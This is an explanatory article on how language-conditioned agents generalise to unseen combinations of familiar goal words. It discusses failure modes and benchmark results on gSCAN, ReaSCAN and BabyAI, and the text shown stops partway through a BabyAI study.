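# How language-conditioned policies behave on unseen combinations of goal words

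## What a new combination of goal words is and how agents are tested on it

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language-conditioned policy is a learned rule that bases each choice on the current scene and a goal stated in words, called the goal phrase. For example, a person types "grasp the red cup", and the policy uses that phrase and a camera picture of the table to choose a small movement of a robot arm. It repeats this with each new picture until the cup is in the gripper or time runs out. Nobody can demonstrate every phrase that a user might type, so it matters how the policy handles phrases outside its training. One such case is a phrase made up entirely of familiar words that never appeared together in training.

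*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution π(a | o, l) over actions a, given observations o and a language instruction l. It defines a task as a set of starting scenes, an instruction, and a success function that takes the whole sequence of states and actions and returns 1 or 0. The policy receives the instruction but never the success function, so any connection between a phrase like "grasp the red cup" and the outcome the experimenter intends has to come from training.

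Training takes one of two main forms, both described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019). In imitation learning, the policy learns from recorded demonstrations, each of which pairs a phrase and a scene with actions that carried out the phrase. Training raises the probability of those actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts without demonstrations and collects numerical rewards. Training shifts the policy towards actions with a larger expected total reward, where a reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ (0 ≤ γ < 1). The rewards depend on whether the scene satisfies the phrase, which a few lines of code can check in a simulator. In other cases, researchers train a second model, called a learned reward function, to check this. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*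 (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) does so for an agent that sets its own goals.

### Familiar words, unfamiliar phrase

A new combination is a goal phrase whose words all occurred in training but never together. The terms for describing tests on such phrases come from work on question answering. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) calls the primitive elements of an example its atoms and the ways of putting them together its compounds. Its atoms are grammar rules, but for goal phrases it is enough to treat the words as atoms and the phrases as compounds. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", an example that *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) repeats from the philosophical literature. An agent shows the same systematic generalization if it handles a new combination correctly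 because each word contributes the same meaning as before, so reaching the right object by luck or habit does not count.

A new combination of goal words is easy to confuse with other kinds of unfamiliar instruction, most clearly one that contains a new word. *BURGER* (2026), which tests robot policies by asking them to draw pictures, reports that the policies failed to draw an object whose category was absent from training, but could draw a cup to the left of an apple without having trained on that arrangement. The first result is not evidence about combinations, because a policy with no experience of a word has nothing to recombine.

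A paraphrase keeps the task and changes the wording, as when "pick up the carrot" becomes "pick up carrot". A longer instruction chains familiar requests together. Hupkes and colleagues test paraphrases, longer instructions and recombination separately, because a model may handle one but not another. Robot studies have begun to do the same. *APT* (2026) includes trials that replace "tea bag" with "tea pouch", trials that send a familiar object to a new destination ("place it on the blue plate"), and trials that put two tasks in one instruction with no marker between them. "Combination" can also refer to the contents of a game rather than the words of a goal. In the game-playing tests in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025), a new combination is a set of familiar characters that never appeared in the same game during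 training.

### A world with nine phrases

For example, an agent might be trained on a grid containing coloured shapes. With three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), there are nine possible phrases of the form "go to the red square". The experimenter removes the "red square" phrase and trains the agent on the other eight. Red squares still appear in the training scenes, so the agent has seen them, but it is never instructed to go to one. After training, the experimenter tests the agent on the ninth phrase zero-shot, meaning without any practice on that phrase. The set of phrases kept back in this way is the held-out split.

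The agent has seen "red" with circles and triangles, and "square" with green and blue. That is enough for a human reader to understand "red square". But an agent could learn the eight training phrases as eight unrelated signals and still perform as well in training as one that learned what each word means.

Keysers and colleagues propose that a fair split should distribute atoms as similarly as possible between training and test, and compounds as differently as possible. They measure the distance between two atom distributions, p and q, as 1 − Σ√(pq), which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The toy split does only moderately well on atoms. "Red" and "square" each make up an eighth of the colour and shape words in training but half of those in the test, so the distance is 1 − 2√(1/8 × 1/2) = 0.5. Keysers and colleagues prefer splits with a distance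 of at most 0.02. Holding out three phrases instead of one, say "red square", "green circle" and "blue triangle", fixes this. Every word then makes up a sixth of both sets, so the distance falls to 0, and all three test phrases are still new.

The novelty of a test's compounds doesn't reliably predict how hard the test will be. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply as the compounds in the test set diverged from those in the training set. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports the opposite, a correlation of 0.94 between divergence and accuracy across 24 datasets. It argues that the measure is too vague for general use, because a large divergence can mean either that the test requires more generalization or that the training set has broader coverage. So a failure rate on one held-out split can't be assumed to hold for another,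 even one that looks equally strict.

The experimenter also needs to run the agent on the eight trained phrases in fresh scenes as a control. If the agent fails there too, its failure on "red square" has little to do with the new combination. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) notes that models can do well on a random split of the data and still fail on recombinations of familiar parts. It adds that robots face a further difficulty because a new instruction also changes the situations they encounter and the movements they have to make.

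### Five things that can happen

An experimenter places the trained agent in a scene with a red square, a blue square, a green square and a red circle, and tells it to go to the red square.

The agent may succeed by going to the goal that the new combination names, and many agents do this for at least some new combinations. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) describes an agent that had learned something general about how word-like symbols combine, but stresses that the agent was far from completely systematic. An agent may succeed on some combinations and fail on others built from equally familiar words.

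An agent given a new phrase may go to the blue square every time, as it would for the trained phrase "blue square". This is familiar-goal fallback, in which the agent carries out a trained goal that resembles the new phrase. The scene can also determine which trained goal the agent substitutes. If training scenes with this layout nearly always came with the phrase "red circle", the agent may head for the red circle regardless of the instruction.

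The agent may show partial compliance, obeying some words of the phrase and ignoring others, by going to any square. A single trip to the blue square can't distinguish this from fallback, because the blue square is both "a square" and the target of a trained phrase. Over repeated trials, an agent that follows only "square" will spread its choices over the three squares and reach the red one about a third of the time, whereas an agent that has fallen back on "blue square" will keep going to the blue one.

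The agent may turn towards the red square, cross the grid, and get stuck behind another object one cell short of it. This is an execution failure, because the agent identified the right target but did not produce the actions needed to reach it.

Or its behaviour may be incoherent. It circles on the spot, or ends up somewhere different each time with no relation to the phrase.

These outcomes differ in how much an onlooker could learn from the phrase about the agent's goal. After an execution failure, "red square" still accurately describes where the agent was heading, even though it scored nothing. After a fallback, the agent has behaved competently, but the phrase describes the wrong goal. With partial compliance, the phrase is half right. A common claim is that a new phrase triggers the behaviour for a similar, familiar goal. This is one of five possibilities, and establishing it requires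 showing where the agent went.

### What a success rate leaves out

Most tests report how often the agent succeeded, but the same success rate can have different causes. Suppose the goal is "red square" and each scene contains a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a green triangle. An agent that picks an object at random would succeed 25 percent of the time. A success rate of 50 percent could come from an agent that ignores "red" and picks randomly between the two squares, one that ignores "square" and picks randomly between the two red objects, or one that understands the whole phrase but fails to reach the object half the time.

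In each case, the relevant baseline is the score of an agent that understands everything except the deciding word. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from its grid-world test, gSCAN, where a score of 53 percent on certain phrases with "small" was what one would expect from guessing between two circles of the right colour.

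A policy that favors one output can score above chance on an instruction it barely understands. In *DexJoCo*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in simulation to pick up a tablet and enter a one-digit password from 1 to 5, then gave it the digit in other forms. It entered the right digit in 36.7 percent of trials with "two" and 38 percent with "one plus one", while guessing among five digits would give 20 percent. But it entered 2 about 35 percent of the time whatever the instruction asked for. When the instruction was "4", a digit it had trained on, it entered 4 in 11.3 percent of trials and 2 in 35.3 percent. A statistical test ruled out complete independence between instruction and output, though the link was only 0.015 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1. "Two" and "one plus one" reword a trained digit, so they are not new combinations in the strict sense, but scores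 on new combinations need the same check. To interpret a score on "red square", one needs to know how often the agent goes to the red square when the phrase is "blue circle".

Other kinds of average have the same weakness. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup close to the toy world, in which a model of a robot arm learned verb-noun phrases such as "grasp red". The smallest version had three verbs and three nouns, and training covered seven of the nine phrases. The researchers measured the error between the movement the model planned and the correct one. The average error stayed fairly low even where the model did badly, because most failures were well-formed plans for the wrong thing, either the right action on a block of another colour or a different action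 altogether. These failures look like partial compliance, and the researchers discovered the pattern only by examining them individually.

One remedy is to score the stages of a task separately. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a policy to grasp a named object from among five on a table. They measured three things over 100 episodes: how often the policy ended up holding the named object, how often it grasped anything, and how often the gripper finished within 5 cm of the named object. Each object had appeared in only three of five table regions during training. In those familiar regions, the gripper reached the named object in 100 percent of episodes but held it at the end in only 44 percent, which suggests trouble with execution. With objects in the two regions held out for testing, the policy still grasped something in 31 percent of episodes,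 but it finished near the named object in only 2 percent and never ended up holding it. The held-out combinations paired objects with places, and every goal phrase had appeared in training, but the same scoring would work equally well for a new combination of words such as "red square".

*One Word, Different Action* (2026) counts a robot's performance on a combined instruction only when the robot has already solved each matching part alone, so that a missing skill isn't mistaken for a failure to combine the parts.

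Neither method shows which goal the agent pursued instead of the right one. A gripper that ends far from the named object may have gone to where that object usually stood in training, to a different object, or nowhere in particular. The three figures would be much the same in each case, so telling the cases apart requires recording where the arm ended up and comparing that with what would be familiar from training.

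## Supervised tests in a grid world: gSCAN

gSCAN is a benchmark from 2020 that resembles the nine-phrase world above, with more colours and with verbs and adverbs added. Ruis and colleagues developed it from SCAN, an older dataset in which a network translates a command such as "jump twice" into the actions "jump jump" without any scene. In gSCAN the correct actions depend on where the named object is, so the network has to work out what the phrase refers to as well as what to do about it.

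### The grid, the commands and the scoring

The world is a six-by-six grid that holds an agent and up to a dozen objects. Each object is a circle, square or cylinder, in red, green, blue or yellow, and in one of four sizes. Instead of a picture, the network receives a list of numbers for each cell that encodes the colour, shape and size of any object in it, plus the agent's position and heading. This removes most of the difficulty of perception, so if a network goes to the wrong object, the cause can't be a colour misjudged in bad lighting.

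A small grammar generates the commands. Each has a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a shape word with an optional colour and size ("small" or "big"), and sometimes an adverb. The network outputs a sequence of actions, drawn from walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. A "push" command requires moving the object until a wall or another object blocks it. Objects of sizes 1 and 2 are light and move one cell per push, while objects of sizes 3 and 4 are heavy and need two pushes per cell.

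Adverbs change the whole action sequence. To go "cautiously", the agent turns left, right, right and left before every step. To go "while spinning", it turns left four times before every step. To go "hesitantly", it pauses after each step, and to go "while zigzagging", it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves.

The training set has 367,933 demonstrations, and a typical command appears with about 177 different scenes. A test example counts as correct only if the entire action string matches the target exactly, so one missing spin scores the same as walking to the wrong object. The original network generates the whole string from the starting scene without seeing the effects of its actions, so it can't correct mistakes along the way.

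Ruis and colleagues removed several kinds of example from the training set and used them only for testing. In three of these held-out splits, the commands combine goal words in ways that never occur in training. Yellow squares appear as targets in training, but are described only without their colour, as in "the small square", so the phrase "yellow square" is new. Red squares appear in training only as background objects, so both the phrase "red square" and the use of one as a target are new. "Pull" and "while spinning" are both common in training but never occur in the same command.

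In the other splits, the combination of words is familiar and the novelty is in the scene. The target may be south-west of the agent, a direction that never occurs in training. The command may say "small circle" when the smallest circle is size 2, though "small" never refers to a circle of that size in training. Or the agent may have to push a square of size 3, which it only pulls or walks to in training.

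### The baseline network and GECA

The baseline encodes the command with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory. It encodes the grid with a convolutional network, which combines each cell with its neighbours. A second recurrent network then outputs the actions one at a time. Training uses imitation learning, which raises the probability of the demonstrated action sequence, p(y | x) = ∏ p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁), where x is the command and starting scene and yⱼ is the j-th action.

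Before each action, the network computes attention weights over the words and over the cells. Each cell k has a score eₖ, which is converted to a weight αₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σ exp(eᵢ), so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The next action depends on the weighted average of the cells. The cell with the largest weight is an imperfect clue to which object the network is using, since the agent may still walk somewhere else.

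Ruis and colleagues also tested the network with good-enough compositional data augmentation (GECA), which creates extra training examples by swapping fragments that appear in the same contexts. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced", it derives "the wug danced". In gSCAN, it might take a demonstration of walking to a red circle and replace the circle with a red square, leaving the actions unchanged. The method doesn't work for gSCAN's verbs and adverbs because they aren't interchangeable.

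The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test set | What is new | Baseline | With GECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the particular scene | 97.7 (0.2) | 87.6 (1.2) |
| Yellow squares | The phrase "yellow square" | 55.0 (39.4) | 34.9 (39.3) |
| Red squares | The phrase "red square", and red squares as targets | 23.5 (21.8) | 78.8 (6.6) |
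| South-west targets | The direction of travel | 0 | 0 |
| Relative "small" | A circle of size 2 as the small one | 35.0 (2.4) | 33.2 (3.7) |
| Pushing a heavy square | Pushing a square of size 3 | 92.5 (6.8) | 86.0 (0.9) |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | The verb and adverb together | 22.7 (4.6) | 11.8 (0.3) |

These scores come from small networks trained from scratch in 2020, and later models have surpassed most of them. They are still worth examining because the errors are of quite different kinds.

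### What went wrong on each split

The standard deviation of 39 on yellow squares means that individual runs varied widely around the average. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, retrained the same network five times and got an average of 30 percent with a standard deviation of 27. Even with the same design and demonstrations, only some runs learned to use "yellow" with "square".

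When the network failed, it had nearly always failed to find the target. It gave its largest attention weight to the target in 94 percent of episodes on the random split, but in only 0.08 percent of the episodes with yellow squares that it got wrong.

The errors on red squares are harder to interpret, because in 47 percent of the failed episodes the network attended most to the target and still produced a wrong action sequence. Ruis and colleagues treat the errors on both splits as failures to identify the target, but the attention figures support that for only about half of the errors on red squares.

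When the command said "red square" without a size word, the baseline succeeded in 8.5 percent of trials, below the 16.7 percent expected from an agent that picked an object at random and walked to it correctly.

An agent that followed only part of the command would have done much better than that. A scene for such a command holds the red square and five objects drawn from the other eleven pairs of colour and shape, so an agent that obeyed only "square" and guessed among the squares would be right nearly half the time, and one that obeyed only "red" about 60 percent of the time. For some reason the network avoided red squares, which had never been a target in training.

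Familiar-goal fallback would produce this result, with the agent going to a red circle or a blue square because it had practised reaching those. But the paper does not report which wrong object the agent approached on this or any other split, so fallback is an inference. A network that attended to the red square and then produced a garbled route would also score below chance, and the 47 percent figure suggests that this sometimes happened.

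GECA raised the score on the phrase "red square" to 98 percent. The augmented training set contained 83,887 examples with a red square as the target, but none of their commands mentioned the colour. The phrase was therefore still new at test time, although the network had practised going to red squares. Much of the baseline's difficulty may have come from a lack of that practice, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that GECA solves the problem of new phrases.

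This explanation doesn't fully account for the yellow squares. The network had been trained to go to them all along, yet with GECA it still scored only 35 percent. The augmented set had 10,936 examples with a yellow square as the target, about an eighth of the number for red squares, so too few examples may be part of the reason. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to a pattern in which commands about yellow squares never contain a colour.

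On south-west targets, the baseline's attention was on the correct cell, but the agent never reached it because the network failed to execute the route. The agent ended in the target's row or column in 63 percent of trials, typically after walking all the way west or all the way south and then failing to turn. An agent that starts facing east needs either three left turns or two right turns, spread over the action sequence, to reach a target in the south-west, and the network never produced such a sequence correctly.

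The evidence suggests that the agent follows only part of a command containing "small". The 53 percent score from the previous section is consistent with an agent that follows the colour and shape but guesses the size. The attention results also support this, since the network attended most to the correct circle in only 4 percent of its errors.

The network scored 92.5 percent on pushing the heavy square, close to its 96.6 percent on "push" commands in the random split. Its training data included 7,656 demonstrations of pulling that same square, always with two actions per cell, and demonstrations of pushing other objects of the same size. The network could apply what it had learned about an object through one verb to another verb.

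The network failed to combine "pull" with "while spinning", although the training set had 66,229 examples with the adverb and 68,700 with the verb. Accuracy fell as the required action sequence grew longer. Adverbs were difficult even without a new combination. After one demonstration of "cautiously", the network got no other commands with that word right, and after 50 demonstrations it got 4.6 percent right. Exact match doesn't show whether the agent in these cases went to the wrong object or went to the right one in the wrong way.

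### Models that find the right object

Most of the target-finding errors had gone by the end of 2021, and researchers removed them by several routes.

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt kept the baseline network but also trained it to predict the target's location. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which collects figures from earlier work, reports that this raised accuracy to 87 percent on yellow squares and 81 percent on red squares, but only to 53 percent on relative "small".

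In *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) built a separate small network for each word and connected them according to the command's grammatical structure. Each network passes on only a map of the grid that marks the cells of interest. For "small yellow circle", the "circle" network marks all circles, the "small" network keeps only the small ones, and the "yellow" network keeps only the yellow ones among those. The network at the root of the structure chooses the action.

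This design builds in the assumption that a word contributes the same thing in every phrase. It reached 95 percent on yellow squares, 68 percent on red squares and 77 percent on "small".

The restriction to maps was essential. When Kuo and colleagues let the word networks exchange arbitrary vectors instead, the score on yellow squares fell to 4 percent, and even the score on the random split fell to 50 percent. A word network may not be able to use vectors from a neighbour it has never been connected to, whereas any word network can use a map.

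The best results used grammatical structure from a parser derived from the grammar that generated gSCAN's commands. With an ordinary English parser, the model scored 81 percent on yellow squares and 40 percent on red squares. So some of the improvement depended on knowledge of the grammar behind the commands, which a robot's designer would not have for everyday requests.

*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) changed the network's representation of the scene to a graph in which each object is a node. The nodes exchange information in a way that depends on the command, so the representation of a circle can reflect the other circles around it. This helps with a relative word such as "small", on which the average rose to 87 percent, although with a standard deviation of 27.

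Qiu and colleagues then outperformed these specialised models with a general-purpose one, a transformer (a network built from layers of attention) with about three million parameters. Its cross-modal attention lets the command and the grid each influence how the network processes the other, whereas in earlier models only the command influenced how the grid was processed.

| Test set | Baseline (2020) | Word networks (2020) | Object graph (2020) | Cross-modal transformer (2021) |
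|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.7 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 99.95 |
| Yellow squares | 55.0 | 94.9 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Red squares | 23.5 | 67.7 | 80.3 | 99.3 |
| South-west targets | 0 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Relative "small" | 35.0 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 99.0 |
| Pushing a heavy square | 92.5 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.98 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7 | 21.0 | 33.6 | 22.2 |

The transformer trained on the same demonstrations as the baseline. When Qiu and colleagues removed only its cross-modal attention, it still scored 97 percent on the random split but fell to 31 percent on yellow squares and 32 percent on red squares. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore perform about equally well on familiar commands but very differently on new phrases such as "yellow square".

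The transformer also needed a lot of data to succeed on such a small language. Its performance on most splits began to fall when it was trained on less than about 40 percent of the roughly 360,000 demonstrations. When Qiu and colleagues removed one shape, one colour and one adverb from the language, the training set shrank to about 110,000 examples, and the model needed more than 80 percent of them. One explanation they offer is that a network trained on fewer combinations is less likely to learn the words separately.

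The success also did not carry over to slightly longer phrases. Qiu and colleagues wrote new commands that identify the target by its position relative to another object, as in "a blue square next to a red circle", and placed lookalikes of the target elsewhere in the grid. They trained the transformer from scratch on about 260,000 such examples, again holding out commands that describe the target as a yellow square. It scored 50 percent on the held-out commands, compared with 99.9 percent in the original test.

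On another split, the target was south-west of its reference object, a relation that the training commands never used. The transformer again scored 50 percent, compared with 82 percent for the 2020 baseline. Removing cross-modal attention, the component that had solved "yellow square", raised its score to 87 percent. No single model did well on all the splits.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) soon superseded that result too, in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*. They gave the transformer one token per grid cell, including the cell's row and column, and let it process the command and the grid separately between the layers that combine them. Their model scored between 96 and 100 percent on each of these splits.

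### The right object, approached in the wrong way

In the table above, the last row and the row for south-west targets hardly change from 2020 to 2021. Qiu and colleagues examined these failures by comparing the agent's final position with the target position, a comparison that exact match leaves out.

On "pull" with "while spinning", the final position was correct in 88 percent of trials, but the full action string was correct in only 22 percent. After a single demonstration of "cautiously", the position was correct in 98 percent of trials and the full string in none. In one example, the agent finds the right object but leaves out some of the required actions. So the transformer followed the part of the phrase that identifies the object but not the part that specifies how to act. This counts as partial compliance as the term is used here, whether the string is missing one spin or all of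 them.

When the target was to the south-west, the agent finished in the correct column in 33 percent of trials and in the correct row in 45 percent, but never in both. In one trial, the command was "walk to a blue square", and the target was one cell west and one cell south of the agent, which was facing east. The agent turned right, walked one cell south, and stopped.

Falling back on a familiar goal doesn't describe these errors well. An agent carrying out a different trained goal would have ended at a different object in many trials, but on the adverb splits this rarely happened. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mostly composing language and actions, and has little to do with finding things in the scene.

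*Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) applied a method used on the original SCAN to the unseen combination of "pull" and "while spinning". The method trains the network to predict extra sequences alongside the actions. A program can derive these sequences automatically for SCAN because its commands, unlike natural requests, come from a formal grammar.

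Ruis and Lake made clearer progress by dividing the work among four modules. A perception module outputs the agent's position and heading and the target's position. A navigation module plans the route, and an interaction module adds the pushes or pulls. A transformation module then rewrites the whole action sequence to suit the adverb. For "while spinning", it inserts four left turns before each move, whether a walk or a pull.

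The researchers also wrote a system of rewriting rules that generates new manners of moving, and added 150 invented adverbs to the four originals. On "pull" with "while spinning", the baseline scored 19 percent in their runs. The modules alone gave 26 percent, the extra adverbs alone gave 25 percent, and the two together gave 77 percent, with a standard deviation of 27, so results still varied widely between training runs. On "cautiously" with five demonstrations, the two together raised the score from 1 percent to 80 percent, and the extra adverbs alone gave 76 percent.

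Ruis and Lake replaced all 150 extra adverbs with a single invented one, a mirror image of "cautiously" in which the agent turns right, left, left and right. This adverb alone produced almost the entire gain on "cautiously". Many adverbs of other types barely helped with that word, so the gain did not come from variety. Ruis and Lake suggest that the models may be relying on "nearest-neighbor-style reasoning" when given a new adverb.

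This gives some indirect support to the idea of a lookup policy, which matches a new phrase to the closest one from training. It concerns what the network needed in training to succeed, and doesn't show what the agent did in the trials it failed. The word "cautiously" had also appeared very rarely in training, whereas "pull" and "while spinning" had both appeared often.

The modules helped unevenly on the other splits. Accuracy rose from 30 to 60 percent on yellow squares, although with standard deviations of around 25 points, and from 37 to 49 percent on relative "small". It barely changed on red squares, from 30 to 32 percent, and stayed at 0 on south-west targets. The transformer of Sikarwar and colleagues also failed on south-west targets and on both adverb splits. They attribute these failures to the part of the model that generates the actions.

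### ReaSCAN and the problem of easy scenes

A score of 99 percent on "yellow square" means less if the agent can reach the yellow square without using both words. *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, 2021) reports that colour and shape were both necessary in only 62.7 percent of gSCAN's test trials with yellow squares. Colour alone was enough in 25.2 percent, because the scene contained no other yellow object, and shape alone was enough in 10.6 percent. For red squares, both words were necessary in 62.5 percent.

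This weakens the evidence from middling scores most. The baseline's 55 percent is poor evidence that it was combining the words, because an agent that used only "yellow" would be guaranteed to succeed in a quarter of the trials and would guess correctly in some of the others. The transformer's 99.9 percent is still good evidence, because an agent that used only one of the two words would often have failed the remaining trials.

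Wu and colleagues also point out that word order is irrelevant in gSCAN. The words in "walk to the red square cautiously" have only one sensible reading even when scrambled, so a network could treat the command as a bag of words. Their benchmark, ReaSCAN, uses longer commands in which order matters, such as one that refers to a cylinder in the same column as a big green circle. It also fills each scene with objects chosen to reveal specific errors. One object would be the target if the network got a colour wrong, another if it swapped the descriptions of two objects, and another if it used only the first half of the command.

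In principle, the agent's final position in such a scene can reveal what error it made, which is often impossible with gSCAN's random objects. However, *ReaSCAN* mainly reports percentages of exact matches, so its results show how much harder the task became but not which distractor misled the agent.

It became considerably harder. The object-graph model, which had scored 80 percent on red squares in gSCAN, scored 42 percent on the corresponding split, and the 2020 baseline scored 15 percent. On yellow squares the object-graph model still scored 92 percent. The distractors also had a large effect. On the longest familiar commands, the baseline scored 53 percent in the designed scenes and 90 percent when the other objects were random. How well an agent appears to understand a phrase therefore depends partly on whether the scene contains objects that would reveal a misreading.

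Sikarwar and colleagues recovered most of the loss a year later. Their transformer scored 99.6 percent on ReaSCAN's yellow squares and 93 percent on its red squares, where the earlier transformer of Qiu and colleagues had scored 59 percent. Part of the improvement came from fixing the input. ReaSCAN includes boxes that can surround other objects, and its encoding added the numbers for a box to those for any object in its top left corner, so neither's colour and size could be recovered. This encoding error had caused some of the failures that looked like failures of language.

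The same researchers tested whether the remaining errors came from finding the target or from reaching it. They froze the part of the network that reads the command and scene, and trained a simple classifier to predict the target's cell from that part's output. The classifier failed on 88 percent of the examples where the full model had failed. Then they trained the full model with the correct cell number appended to each command, and it scored 99.9 percent on every split, which shows that it could reach the target once it had the location.

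*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) generalises this into a criticism of both gSCAN and ReaSCAN. It argues that once a network has identified the target, the route usually follows directly from the grid, so the benchmarks mainly test whether a network can connect words to objects. This is a fair description of ReaSCAN, whose published splits don't test new directions or new adverbs, but it doesn't fit the gSCAN splits that stayed unsolved longest, where the agent's attention or final position was right but its actions were wrong.

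### One network that combines words, and one that falls back

To study how a network can handle new combinations correctly, Sikarwar and colleagues simplified the task. The network receives a grid and two words, such as "red cylinder", and only has to identify the right cell. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and one attention head, holding out combinations such as "red circle". It scored 100 percent on the held-out combinations, though for one of the splits they first had to change the training distribution.

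The network was small enough to reverse-engineer. It selects the cell with the highest score, and the score of cell i is Lᵢ ≈ 2 + Σ αᵢⱼsⱼ, where the sum runs over the words j in the command. The term αᵢⱼsⱼ is large if the object in the cell has the property that word j names, and small otherwise. For "red cylinder", a cell with a red cylinder gets two large terms, a cell with a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one, and a cell with a green square gets none.

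"Red" adds the same amount whatever word follows it, so a new pair of words needs no special treatment. This is full systematic generalization, and the mechanism is visible. The runners-up are always objects that match one of the two words, so a mistake by a network of this kind would probably look like partial compliance. The result holds for a toy task with clean symbols and doesn't establish that the larger transformers work the same way.

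The full-sized transformer scored 27 percent on one ReaSCAN split, where all the words in the test commands were familiar and only their arrangement was new. In the training commands, the target could be a red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder and in the same column as a green circle, with both conditions applying to the square. The test commands replaced "and" with a second "that is", so the last condition applied to the cylinder instead.

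Sikarwar and colleagues suspected that the model was treating the new command as if it were the familiar one. They changed the second "that is" back to "and" in every test command and found that the model's outputs for the two versions were identical 93 percent of the time. Only 27 percent of its outputs were correct for the new command, so in at least 65 percent of trials the model carried out the familiar command and got the new one wrong.

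This is familiar-goal fallback. Unlike the inference about red squares, this conclusion rests on a direct comparison of behaviour. The model answered the "and" versions correctly 99 percent of the time.

Sikarwar and colleagues think the model's reading is reasonable and the test is unfair. In the training set, "and" and "that is" both connected one condition to the next, and the demonstrations never showed a difference in meaning. Across ReaSCAN's test sets, replacing every "and" with "that is" left 93.5 percent of the model's predictions unchanged on average. When the researchers added nested commands to the training set and tested the model on commands nested one level deeper, it scored 85.6 percent.

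## Agents acting in interactive worlds: BabyAI and related studies

The original gSCAN network outputs its whole route before taking the first step. An interactive agent chooses one action, sees what has changed, and then chooses the next, so it can recover from a wrong turn. It can also recover after going to the wrong object, which makes its scores harder to interpret, because an agent that visits every object in the room will eventually reach the red ball even if it doesn't understand the words "red ball".

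### The worlds, the instructions and the missing split

Much of the work on such agents uses BabyAI, a collection of grid worlds introduced by Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018). A world is either a single small room or a maze of rooms, with balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. The agent can turn, move forward, pick things up, put them down and open doors. At each step it receives the instruction and a view of the 7×7 patch of grid in front of it, so it often has to search for an object before going to it.

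A small grammar generates BabyAI's instructions. Each instruction starts with "go to", "pick up", "open" or "put", followed by a description such as "a red ball" or "the key behind you", and words like "then" and "after" can join several requests. The grammar allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. A program called the verifier checks whether the agent's actions achieved the goal. It accepts any object that fits the description, so the agent can complete "go to a red door" by going to any red door.

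Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built BabyAI to measure sample efficiency, meaning how many demonstrations or practice episodes an agent needs before it can follow instructions. They hoped that people would eventually do the teaching, and hundreds of thousands of demonstrations are too many to ask of a person. In BabyAI, a hand-written bot takes the place of the human teacher. The 19 levels range from reaching the only object in an empty room, which requires no language, to following long instructions in mazes with locked doors.

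BabyAI's training and test missions can come from the same random generator. Nearly every long instruction in a test will be new to the agent, since no agent trains on all of the roughly 10¹⁹ possible instructions, but "red" and "ball" will have appeared together many times. A high score on a standard level is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle new combinations of words. As McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) point out in *FOSSIL*, BabyAI has no setting that makes test missions differ systematically from training missions. It also places the objects before it generates the instruction, so an agent can complete some missions without the skill the level is supposed to test.

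Researchers who wanted held-out combinations had to add them. The simplest way is to generate many missions and remove those that contain the chosen combinations before training. *FOSSIL* instead introduces BABYAI-XGEN, a modified generator in which the experimenter lists the forbidden objects in advance.

### Reaching the right object by trying them all

GoToLocal is the BabyAI level closest to the nine-phrase toy world. It has one room, several objects and instructions such as "go to the red ball". *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (Spilsbury and Ilin, 2022) uses a version with an 8×8 grid and a limit of 64 steps, which often lets the agent visit several objects. If the agent only had to face the right object to succeed, it could ignore the instruction and go round the room until it did so.

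Spilsbury and Ilin therefore require the agent to perform a separate "done" action in front of its chosen object. Doing so in front of the wrong cell ends the episode with no reward, so the agent can no longer succeed by trying every object.

In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) held out "yellow box" as the object to go to or pick up, and "blue ball" as the object that another object must be placed next to. Training still included yellow keys and green boxes. The training data came from a randomly acting agent, which made ten attempts at each of 128 missions for a single-room level and ten times as many for a maze. A transformer was trained on this data to predict the next action, given either the instruction or the reward that the attempt should earn. Some versions also received automatic feedback sentences, for example that the agent can't walk through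 a wall or has just completed part of its task.

The researchers measured the share of subgoals completed. The instruction "Put a yellow ball next to the green box" has four subgoals, and the first is going to the ball. The feedback program counted a "go to" request as complete as soon as the agent faced the right object.

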